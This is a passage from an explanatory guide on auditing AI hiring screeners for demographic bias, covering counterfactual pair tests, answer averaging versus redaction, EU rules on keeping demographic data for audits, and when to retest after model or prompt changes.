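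In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had one small model imitate how Black and White men and women might phrase a question about someone's income, and had another answer it. Taking the majority answer across several rewordings of the question lowered the largest divergence between groups, on their measure, from 0.16 to about 0.09. The groups are imitated writing styles of the people asking, so this is only weak evidence for combining answers about applicants.

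Compared with redaction, averaging leaves the text natural and avoids refusals over strange labels. It needs two model calls per case for gender, and twelve for two genders and six racial groups. It also fails when a case makes no sense after a swap. For a plain name on a résumé, redaction is simpler. Averaging makes more sense when the decision needs the marker in some form, such as a language the applicant speaks, and every swapped version would still meet the job's requirement.

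### Holding demographic data for an audit

Pair tests need no information about real applicants, because the tester writes the markers into the text. Comparing selection rates and error rates across groups requires applicants' demographic data, which an employer can easily forget to keep when it redacts applications. Without any record of ethnicity, the employer can't find out whether its screener rejects one ethnic group more often.

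In the EU the difficulty is also legal. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

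Pair tests also have a legal role, because providers must consider synthetic data first. A provider should run these tests and then explain what they can't show, such as different error rates among real applicants.

An employer that buys a screener is usually a deployer under the Act rather than a provider, so the 2024 exception doesn't cover it. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other kinds of AI system. The final law can differ from the proposal, so an organisation should check the wording in force and the date it applies from before collecting any data. Until then, it is safer to have the provider run the audit, or to ask applicants for explicit consent with a real option to decline. People who decline may differ from those who agree, so the auditor should report how many declined.

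### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and software tested. *DeFrame* (2026) cites research in which measured bias varied substantially with the instruction format, the examples in the prompt and whether debiasing text was added. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites another study in which minimal changes to a prompt often reversed the bias.

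So any edit to the prompt, an update to the redaction software or a stricter acceptance threshold calls for a retest, just as a change of model version does. A change of hosting provider also calls for one, given Gemini's odd results in the triage audit.

Repeating the full evaluation after every change would be excessive. A fixed set of 600 pairs, enough to detect the 4-point gap in the earlier example, can catch a serious failure before a change goes live. The same run should include some repeated inputs and some harmless rewordings, because a change may make the model much less stable without affecting the gap. A change that passes can then go through the full evaluation. If the team uses the fixed set to adjust its prompt, the next test needs new cases.

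Young and Matthews also recommend counterfactual audits while a system is in use, with flip rates tracked for each subgroup. Frequent tests produce false alarms. At a 5% significance level, twelve monthly tests of an unbiased system have a 46% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. After a first alarm, the organisation should repeat the test on fresh cases. If the gap appears again, it should go back to the last version that passed, or have people make the decisions until it has fixed the new version.
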